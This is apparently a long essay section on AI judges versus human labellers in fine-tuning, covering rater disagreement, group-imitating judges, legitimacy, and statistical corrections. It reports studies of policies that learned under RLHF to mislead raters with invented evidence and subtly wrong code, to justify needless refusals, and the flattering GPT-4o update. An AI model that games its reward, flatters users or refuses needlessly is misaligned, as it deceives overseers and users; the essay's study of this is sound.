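Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested judges and reward models on requests that have many good answers. They collected 31,250 human labels, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed most and where they thought the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since a correlation falls when the answers differ less in quality, even if the judge is no worse. It still matters for training, because a judge that scores two equally good answers differently rewards one more than the other when people on the whole have no preference.

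Disagreement can also disappear before labelling starts, if the answers to choose from are all alike. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. A labeller choosing between two river metaphors can't show a preference for a different metaphor, and including answers from a second model may not provide one.

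Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that the original study's comparison was too easy. Its baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so a smaller effect remains.

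When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 time metaphors mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if given the same task. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Across 12 topics, the most effective rewordings of the request cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

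### Training a judge on the whole spread of ratings

A judge can learn to predict how people's ratings divide instead of only the most common rating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train it on the share of people who chose each option. If three of five raters prefer A, one prefers B and one calls it a tie, the target is 60%, 20% and 20%. Five people give only a rough estimate of the true shares, so the method also shifts the target slightly in the direction that most increases the judge's current error. This discourages the judge from memorising patterns that depend on who happened to rate the item.

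The researchers measured the remaining gap by KL divergence, for which lower is better. For a sense of scale, if people split 60 to 40, a judge that predicts 99 to 1 scores about 1.2 and one that predicts 80 to 20 scores about 0.1. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Task | Untrained judge | Trained on the majority label | Trained on the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
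| Same task, other texts (MNLI) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Preferences between chatbots (MT-Bench) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The improvement over majority labels is smallest for chatbot preferences, the task closest to fine-tuning. MT-Bench guarantees only one human rater per comparison, so there is often little variation between raters to learn from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most existing datasets have a single label per item.

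Even a perfect judge of this kind would not protect the minority by itself. If it reports a 60–40 split, an ordinary reward model turns that into a reward gap of 0.4, and training at β = 10 still produces A 98% of the time. The developer has to use the spread, for instance by applying less optimization pressure on disputed requests or by training the policy to ask what the user needs.

Reasoning models may be worse than ordinary chat models at predicting how people disagree. Ni and colleagues tested 60 set-ups on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences. They compared DeepSeek's R1, and smaller models trained on its outputs, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items where between a third and a half of raters dissented, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason first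 improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so written reasoning doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers suspect the reasoning models' training, which rewards finding the one right answer.

### Judges that imitate groups of people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is still the fullest record of how preferences vary between groups. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because random samples of 100 people also ranked the leading models quite differently.

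Those models are long obsolete, but the findings on who gains and loses are still useful. In the American sample, no model was people's first choice more than 45% of the time, even against only three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average outcome for the whole population was better than when the 100 were representative of it, but non-white participants were worse off.

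Since recruiting such panels is expensive, a developer might ask a judge to answer as a member of each group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. With no group in the prompt, the judges' ratings came closest to those of white and college-educated people. Naming a group barely changed the average fit of the instruction-tuned models, but this average combined gains for some groups with losses for others. The results for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, show why:

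| Group named in the prompt | How the group's ratings differ from the overall average | How far the prompt moved the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The judges exaggerated the real difference for Black raters by about half, and for women they introduced a difference that is barely present in the women's own ratings. When a judge was asked to answer as a Black rater, its offensiveness ratings matched those of Black raters less closely than when it was given no group. The loss was equivalent to moving about 30% of the judge's ratings one step further from the Black raters' ratings on the five-point scale.

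The pretrained versions of the same models were less accurate overall, but naming a group did improve their fit for every group. Fine-tuning, and not just a lack of information about these groups, may therefore have caused the stereotyping. Each text has only about six ratings, so a group's ratings of any one text come from very few people.

### Could models represent more people than a labelling team?

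Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human labelling was never very representative. InstructGPT's answers reflected the judgements of about 40 contractors, whereas a language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this reply. The researchers used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of a target group. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from members of the group. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even if that person belonged to it.

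Three to five labels are a low standard. If 60% of a group find a comment toxic, the average of four labels is typically off by about 24 percentage points, while the average of 50 is off by about 7. Asking the same model again helps little, because it gives nearly the same estimate each time. But many preference datasets contain only one label per item, and the model's estimate could be an improvement for a developer with that budget.

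Differences in method and measurement help reconcile this result with the failed imitations. Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues asked the judge to answer as a member of the group and read off its probabilities for each rating. This matters because Ni and colleagues found that, in over 90% of comparisons, asking a model to state a percentage predicted the human split better than sampling its answers. The studies by Amin and Occhipinti also measured different things. An estimate can get a group's average right but miss disagreement within the group, as with the Reddit comment that men and women rated 0.375 on average.

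Amin and colleagues themselves expect models to do worse on rare groups and specific combinations of identities. They also consider people essential when participation matters in itself, such as when a developer invites the public to help write a constitution.

The reply is therefore persuasive about what models could contribute, but ordinary AI feedback doesn't use this ability. Developers usually prompt a judge model to pick the better answer, not to estimate what share of each group would choose it. A developer who did request these estimates would still need labels from those groups to check them. The estimates are most likely to be wrong for small groups, whose members are the hardest to recruit. The crowdworkers who do respond may also be pasting in a language model's answer.

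## Which parts of human supervision can be replaced

Suppose a developer had a judge that predicted every human label perfectly, instantly and at almost no cost. Given two replies about moving an elderly father into a care home, it would predict which one each labeller would choose, including labellers who disagree with the majority. If the supervision still lacked something, inaccurate prediction could not be the reason.

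Besides producing labels, people who supervise fine-tuning provide information about what people want, notice unforeseen faults, choose and revise the rules, and answer for the result. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) cites the legal scholar Robert Post, who compares AI decisions to those of a jury that takes an opinion poll instead of deciding for itself whether someone acted reasonably. A perfect AI judge would be equivalent to that poll without the sampling error. The jury might have reached the same verdict without the poll, so Post's objection must concern something other than accuracy.

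### A perfect copy of flawed labels

An AI judge that predicted every human label would also reproduce the bad ones. For example, a perfect copy of the harmlessness labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers would have produced the same evasive assistant as the original labels did.

People also approve answers because they can't see their flaws. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this worse. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People then checked answers from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had written them. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten student programmers had ten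 minutes.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading: general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. On reading questions that both versions got wrong, the share of answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward. The policy had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

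The programming task comes close to a real version of the thought experiment. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first studied how the students checked programs. The students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at .59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (.63). After training on it, the policy wrote programs that passed simple tests and avoided the errors people usually look for, but the programs were harder to read and often still wrong. Copying the students' verdicts more closely would not have helped, because the verdicts themselves were flawed.

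The models were small and are now old, and a developer could give raters more time. Model judges have the same weakness. For example, Liu and colleagues' policy learned to justify needless refusals. People also provided the correct answers in the reading task, working in groups of three to five with no time limit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against hurried rating, but not against human judgement in general.

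Some of the labels that developers buy from people may not be human judgements. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One source said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". A dismissed contractor described needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work. Reviewers look for signs like repetitive words and very quick completion, but an internal document forbids them to use AI detectors because these are unreliable. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using one.

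Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training, but were unsure whether the sabotage had made much difference. Cox's sources are too few and anonymous to show how common either practice is.

A few labellers who deliberately choose the worse answer probably don't make much difference. If 5% of labellers always did this, an answer that should win 70% of comparisons would still win 66.5%. Labels copied from a model are more harmful because their errors tend to be in the same direction. They also distort the usual test of a model judge, which is how often it agrees with people. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, but a fifth of the "human" labels are its own, its measured agreement rises to 76%.

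Replacing labels like these with a good judge would lose very little. But people found the problems, by spending more time on an answer, reviewing the contractors' work, or noticing that the assistant was evasive.

### Preferences that change and cases nobody has judged

A judge that perfectly predicts today's labels will become less accurate if people change their minds. If they changed their minds about 1% of pairs each month and never changed back, the judge would be wrong on about 11% of pairs after a year. The developer would need new evidence from people to discover this.

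What people use a model for can change just as quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. An agreeable tone may suit a question about dinner but not one about leaving a marriage. Labels collected mostly on everyday requests would provide little information about how a model should answer such personal questions.

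An even better judge might also predict future labels, but people would still have no settled opinion on some requests. For example, users might start asking for messages in the voice of a dead parent. A labeller who has never thought about this could pick an answer, and the judge could predict that choice. After talking to bereaved friends, the same labeller might choose differently. Even if the judge could predict both choices, the developer would have to decide which one should count, because better prediction could not settle that question.

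Abiri makes a related argument that human judgement develops through discussion in a community, while an AI system calculates from a fixed set of data. His example is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from people in the United States. Delphi answered that killing a tyrant was wrong, but that killing a "Tyrant" with a capital T was okay. The example is weak evidence about judges in general, since a perfect judge would never make this mistake. The stronger part of the argument is that labels record judgements people have already made, and people keep making new ones.

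Complaints, corrections and abandoned conversations also show what people want, so this information does not have to come from paid labelling. Better models could learn more from these sources. Developers could then manage with far fewer labels, but they would still depend on people to express their preferences in some way.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of people noticing what the measurements missed is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI overruled those people and released the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

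OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so human feedback probably contributed to the fault.

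Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Experienced staff talked to the model as well. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but a few said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

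OpenAI then had to choose between good measurements and a vague impression. It released the model because users had responded well, and now calls that decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and internal signals had shown that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

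A judge that perfectly predicted thumbs-up ratings would have approved this update, just as the A/B test did. The testers had an advantage because they could mention something nobody had asked about. But they didn't identify the fault, and impressions like theirs are hard to act on. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and says that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky".

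A rough calculation shows why the decision was difficult. Suppose one release in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 17%. Most of their warnings would be false alarms, but a one-in-six chance of harming some of 500 million users would still justify a delay. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the A/B results are good. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy and planned to try some models with volunteers before release.

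A model might have noticed the flattery too if OpenAI had asked it to describe anything strange about the new version, so detection doesn't have to remain a human task. But whoever or whatever does it must be independent of the feedback used in training. OpenAI's testers judged the model by the company's written specification and their own taste, whereas a judge trained on the same thumbs-up ratings would probably have shared the fault. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, which suggests that making judges more accurate will not automatically make them independent.

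### Who chooses the rules

Even if an AI judge predicted human labels perfectly, a developer would still have to decide whose labels it should predict and what to ask the labellers. Written rules make these decisions easier to see. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind ordinary RLHF.

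The public can also help to write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They asked 1,002 American adults to vote on principles for a chatbot and propose their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated levels of agreement:

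consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A principle supported by 90% of the larger group (708 members) and 50% of the smaller (386 members) would have 76% support overall but score only 0.45, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. A principle with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. This gives each large group something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring does not protect a minority spread across both groups, such as the 14% who oppose the second principle.

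The researchers still made many of the important choices. They decided to consult Americans, left out people who had never heard of generative AI, and wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. They removed unsuitable proposals, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, which a constitution alone could not make the model do. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

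A model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public constitution tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. Huang and colleagues showed that the public can supply workable principles, but they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

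A perfect judge could have predicted all the votes in this project. If it could also have predicted which principles people would propose, the project could have run without participants. Whether their absence matters depends on whether participation has value beyond the information it provides.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls this document the "final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers, so it guides much of the automated feedback. Anthropic did not base the document on a public vote, but it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Models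 can therefore already help write the rules they are trained on, though the company decides what to adopt.

### Why accuracy may not confer authority

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. He uses *legitimacy* to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who exercise it do so rightfully. His argument has four premises:

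1. AI systems exercise power over people, for example by ranking what they read or screening their job applications.
2. Stable power needs people to accept it as rightful, because coercion alone is costly and fragile.
3. People judge this by who made the rules, whether they can understand the reasons for decisions, and whether they can challenge them.
4. Accurate decisions provide none of these things by themselves.

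It follows that a system can be accurate and still lack authority. The first premise is easy to accept when an agency uses a model to decide who receives benefits. It is weaker for a chatbot that users can stop using, although a company that sets the default behaviour for hundreds of millions of people has unusual influence. The second premise comes from political sociology. Abiri supports the third with research by the legal scholar Tom Tyler, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly.

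Abiri's main evidence for the fourth premise is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. This shows that a useful service can lack legitimacy. But people also complained about results, such as harassment and false information, so the example doesn't show that they would have resisted a system without these problems.

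The conclusion is also modest, because if legitimacy is a matter of belief, people could come to accept a perfect judge. In his earlier article, Abiri goes further and agrees with Post that AI "cannot be a member of any human community". On this view, however accurate AI becomes, it cannot take part in the public discussion that gives law its authority.

One objection is that hired labellers never had this authority either. Nobody elected InstructGPT's contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions, and users could not question them or appeal against their choices. If an AI judge that follows a published constitution replaces them, the public loses no power and can read and criticise the constitution.

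This objection is convincing about labelling, but it leaves open who should write the instructions, which was already an open question. Abiri agrees that a published constitution makes an AI system as a whole easier to assess, even if individual decisions remain opaque. But he thinks that one written by a private company lacks the authority of rules that a political community makes for itself. He compares it to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about content on Facebook. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify the company's power to make them.

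Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, make a similar criticism of Claude's constitution. They credit Anthropic with openness but point out that the company writes, interprets and revises the rules itself. The constitution's authority is also limited in practice. Anthropic states that the document covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones, and Klaassen and Schroeder report that a company spokesperson said models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, is more favourable and suggests that the approach might help shape AI governance.

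Abiri proposes that each country write its own AI constitution and require or strongly encourage developers to train on it. The public would first learn about the subject and submit ideas, and a smaller group of experts and representatives would then draft the text in relative privacy. Voters or an elected body would have to approve it. Public "AI courts" would then decide example cases, such as whether a lending system had discriminated against applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and developers would use the decisions to train later models.

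He presents this as a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training does what its developers claim. That assumption is doubtful, given Lindsey's assessment that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. The public could approve a constitution that the resulting model did not reliably follow. Developers would still need to test the model's behaviour, and someone would need the power to act on the results.

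### Who answers for the result

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret user feedback correctly. The users who clicked thumbs-up were not to blame, and a judge model that predicted their clicks would not have been either. Being responsible means explaining what went wrong, correcting it and accepting the consequences. A model could write the explanation and even restore the earlier version, but it has no money to compensate anyone and can't be fired.

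Labellers carried little of this responsibility. A contractor could lose work for careless labelling, but a user who received bad advice from ChatGPT would have no reason to pursue that contractor. Replacing labellers therefore leaves responsibility with the developer, but it can make that responsibility harder to exercise if nobody there has read enough of the outputs to know what training rewarded. Replacing them also removes people who can object to instructions or speak to a reporter, as Cox's sources did.

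Klaassen and Schroeder consider what would happen if Anthropic changed the rules after a hospital had organised its work around Claude. They ask who would be liable if the model's behaviour changed, what the hospital should tell its patients, and what recourse it would have. Claude's constitution doesn't settle these questions. Contracts and usage policies settle some, but the company can amend its terms by giving notice. More accurate feedback might make such a change safer, but it would not give the hospital any right to challenge the change.

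### What better models would change

Askell and colleagues defend human oversight partly because people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement. This argument depends on the current limits of models and of the methods for checking them, and they expect to give Claude more autonomy as research makes such trust possible. Until then, when Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes "get the final say".

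The same limits apply to detecting faults. If a model found unforeseen faults more reliably than expert testers, and did so independently of the feedback used in training, a developer would have good reason to rely on it. But its greater reliability would be hard to establish, because people could confirm the faults it reported but might never learn about those that both they and the model had missed. Whether people could ever safely hand this last check over to a model is disputed.

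Model limitations are only part of the reason information from people is needed. Better models will probably need fewer labels to predict what people want, but it will still be necessary to find out when people have changed their minds.

Accuracy alone is not enough for a model to replace people in choosing the rules or taking responsibility for the result. Askell and colleagues give weight to whether the process that shapes the future is fair, inclusive and legitimate, as well as to its outcome. A model can draft rules, predict how people would vote on them and warn of their consequences without having any right to impose them. Post and an earlier article by Abiri both imply that a model could never acquire that right, because it does not belong to the community. Abiri's definition of legitimacy is less strict, since people might vote to let a model decide certain questions, much as they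 now leave some decisions to independent experts. The model's authority would then come from the vote, and people would need to keep the power to reverse it.

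## How far a small number of human labels can go

A developer who still needs human judgement doesn't need people to label every answer. If people label a small random sample of the answers the AI judge has labelled, the developer can measure the judge's average error and use it to correct the judge's results on the rest.

### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose a judge compares a new policy's answers with an older model's on 10,000 prompts and gives the new policy a win rate of 60%. The developer then has both the judge and people label 500 further pairs of answers. On these pairs, the win rate is 61% by the judge's labels and 54% by people's, so the judge overstates it by 7 points:

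corrected win rate = 60% − (61% − 54%) = 53%

This method is now called *prediction-powered inference*, although Xia and colleagues trace the idea to survey statistics of the 1970s.

If the judge and people agree on 80% of the pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true win rate probably lies between 49% and 57%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels, and another 90,000 judge labels would hardly reduce it. The human labels alone would have given 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels made the estimate only slightly more precise.

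The correction assumes that the 500 pairs represent the other 10,000. A random draw from the same prompts and the same two models ensures this on average, but 500 labels left over from an earlier project may not be representative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are especially fragile, because a correction may fit one model better than another. If a judge overrates a wordy model by 7 points and a concise one by 2, subtracting 7 from both would make the concise model's score 5 points too low.

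Corrections can be small. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which tests question answering from conflicting sources, used a human audit of 200 items to adjust a judge's results. The estimated rate of invented claims rose from 33.1% to 34.8%, and the rate of correctly resolved conflicts fell from 52.5% to 51.2%. The published margins of error cover variation between runs but not the sampling error from auditing only 200 items. If people had disagreed with the judge on 5% of those items, the correction's standard error from sampling alone would be about 1.6 points, roughly as large as the correction itself.

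### What unlimited judge labels are worth

The simple correction can be improved by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = people's score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 53.4% and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points.

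The correlation ρ between the judge's labels and people's labels limits the improvement, however many labels the judge adds. With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, each human label is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. When wins and losses are equally common and the judge has no overall bias, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 80% agreement means a correlation of 0.6.

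| Agreement with people | Correlation | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 595 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 781 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,389 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,632 |

At 80% agreement, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56. People agree with one another about summaries roughly three quarters of the time, and a judge that agrees with people at that rate saves less.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the ceiling is at most 2 in an important case. A model's score here is the share of its answers that people would accept. If the judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. An unbiased method that draws its human sample at random can then at most double the effective number of human labels. The lower rows of the table exceed 2 because they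 assume a score of 50%, which is well below the judge's agreement rate.

A judge's agreement with experts is less informative when the model being graded is usually right. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that marked one answer in ten wrong at random would agree with experts 82% of the time and get the average score right, but its labels would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A much better judge might catch every wrong answer but also fail one right answer in nine. It would agree with experts 90% of the time, yet each human label combined with its labels would be worth only 1.8 human labels used alone.

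The theorem matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. If a judge uses its own answers as the answer key, a better model is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that this can reverse a ranking. Without a correction, a judge with 85% agreement could misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so two equally good models could appear 30 points apart.

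The experiments used MMLU and MT-Bench, with models that are now old. With right-or-wrong labels, the ceiling stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often much lower. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. The theorem also allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises to 4.

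A developer can also accept a little bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it reports false ones. They restrict both rates to ranges that the human sample makes plausible, which prevents a small sample from producing absurd values. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. Applying it separately to items grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels.

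Adding judges doesn't remove the need for people either, since judges share many errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models whether one sentence follows from another and ran similar comparisons on two related tasks. The panel matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. They estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar judges would barely improve this. Replacing one or two of the strongest judges in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones helped more, and also slightly raised the panel's accuracy.

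### Correcting the training labels

The same idea can correct a policy's training as well as its score. Suppose a judge picks the padded answer in 70% of otherwise equal pairs, while people pick it half the time. A policy trained with DPO on the judge's labels would learn a reward gap of log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, in favour of padding. Adding 500 human labels to 10,000 from the judge would lower the padded answers' share of wins to only 69% and the gap to 0.80. Simply mixing the two sets of labels therefore removes little of the bias, which may be one reason it brought no gain in the Google trials.

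Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it from the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The judge also labels every pair in the human set, and their *debiased DPO* minimises

average loss on the AI-labelled set − average over the human set of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

In the padding example, with every weight w equal to 1, the human set shows that the judge favours padding 20 points too often. Subtracting that difference removes the excess from the whole AI-labelled set, and the learned gap falls to zero.

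The two losses cancel where the judge and the person agree. Where they disagree, the correction penalises the policy in proportion to how strongly it prefers the judge's choice. This penalty has no natural stopping point, so long training on a few hundred disputed pairs could push a flexible policy too far towards the person's choice.

The weights matter when the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets contain different kinds of answers, for instance because people labelled an older model's output. For each answer in a human-labelled pair, the developer divides its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. The pair's weight, w, is the product of its two ratios. If one answer is twice as likely under the newer model and the other is 1.5 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 3. Xia and colleagues estimated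 the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. Weighting can't help where the policy now writes answers unlike any in the human-labelled set.

(Xia and colleagues' β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a gentler push.)

The method was tested with three deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first answer, one the longer answer, and one the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. These judges agreed with the correct labels only 63–67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training pairs had correct labels.

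| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, debiased DPO | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (sentiment model) | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries (GPT-6 Luna) | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue (GPT-6 Luna) | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

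The figures are win rates against a baseline for each task. The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on all correct ones. For summaries, debiased DPO with 10% correct labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%, so it would need about a third as many correct labels. Estimating the weights instead of setting them all to 1 added only about half a point, less than the margin of error.

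Models supplied all the "human" labels in these experiments: Haiku for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model for film reviews. Each result comes from a single trained policy. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the correct 20% of labels, so they show that correcting for the bias works better than mixing the two sets of labels, but not how much the biased labels added. Labels from real people would conflict with one another more than Haiku's do, and a real judge's biases would be less regular.

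### Choosing what people label

If a judge labels 75% of pairs correctly and people relabel a random sample, only about a quarter of the human labels correct an error, and the rest confirm what was already right. A developer can instead try to send people the pairs the judge most likely got wrong.

Disagreement between judges is one sign of a difficult pair. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a method for evaluating grammar corrections, trained on labels from three judges that compare pairs of corrections. Four people checked 100 pairs. When they reached a consensus, it matched the judges' choice on 77.4% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and 57.9% of those where the judges split two to one.

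From these figures, disagreement between the judges appears useful for finding errors, but not sufficient. If the same rates held for a large dataset in which the judges split on a fifth of the pairs, sending only those pairs to people would miss about 68% of the errors, because the unanimous pairs, despite their lower error rate, are four times as numerous.

A *router* learns which items to send to people. Miranda and colleagues, in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), trained a model to predict how good a reward model a given mix of human and AI labels would produce, then searched for a promising mix. Such a router needs pairs that both people and an AI judge have labelled before it can save any human labelling. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data that starts without a large labelled set. The system estimates whether a model's quick label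 is good enough, whether written reasoning would help, or whether a person should decide. The human decisions can then be used to improve the prompts, the rules and the router. The system treats these decisions as correct, although the paper acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

#### Using a reward model to find mistakes

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported some of the largest savings. They had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair in a dataset, trained a reward model on those choices, and ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one.

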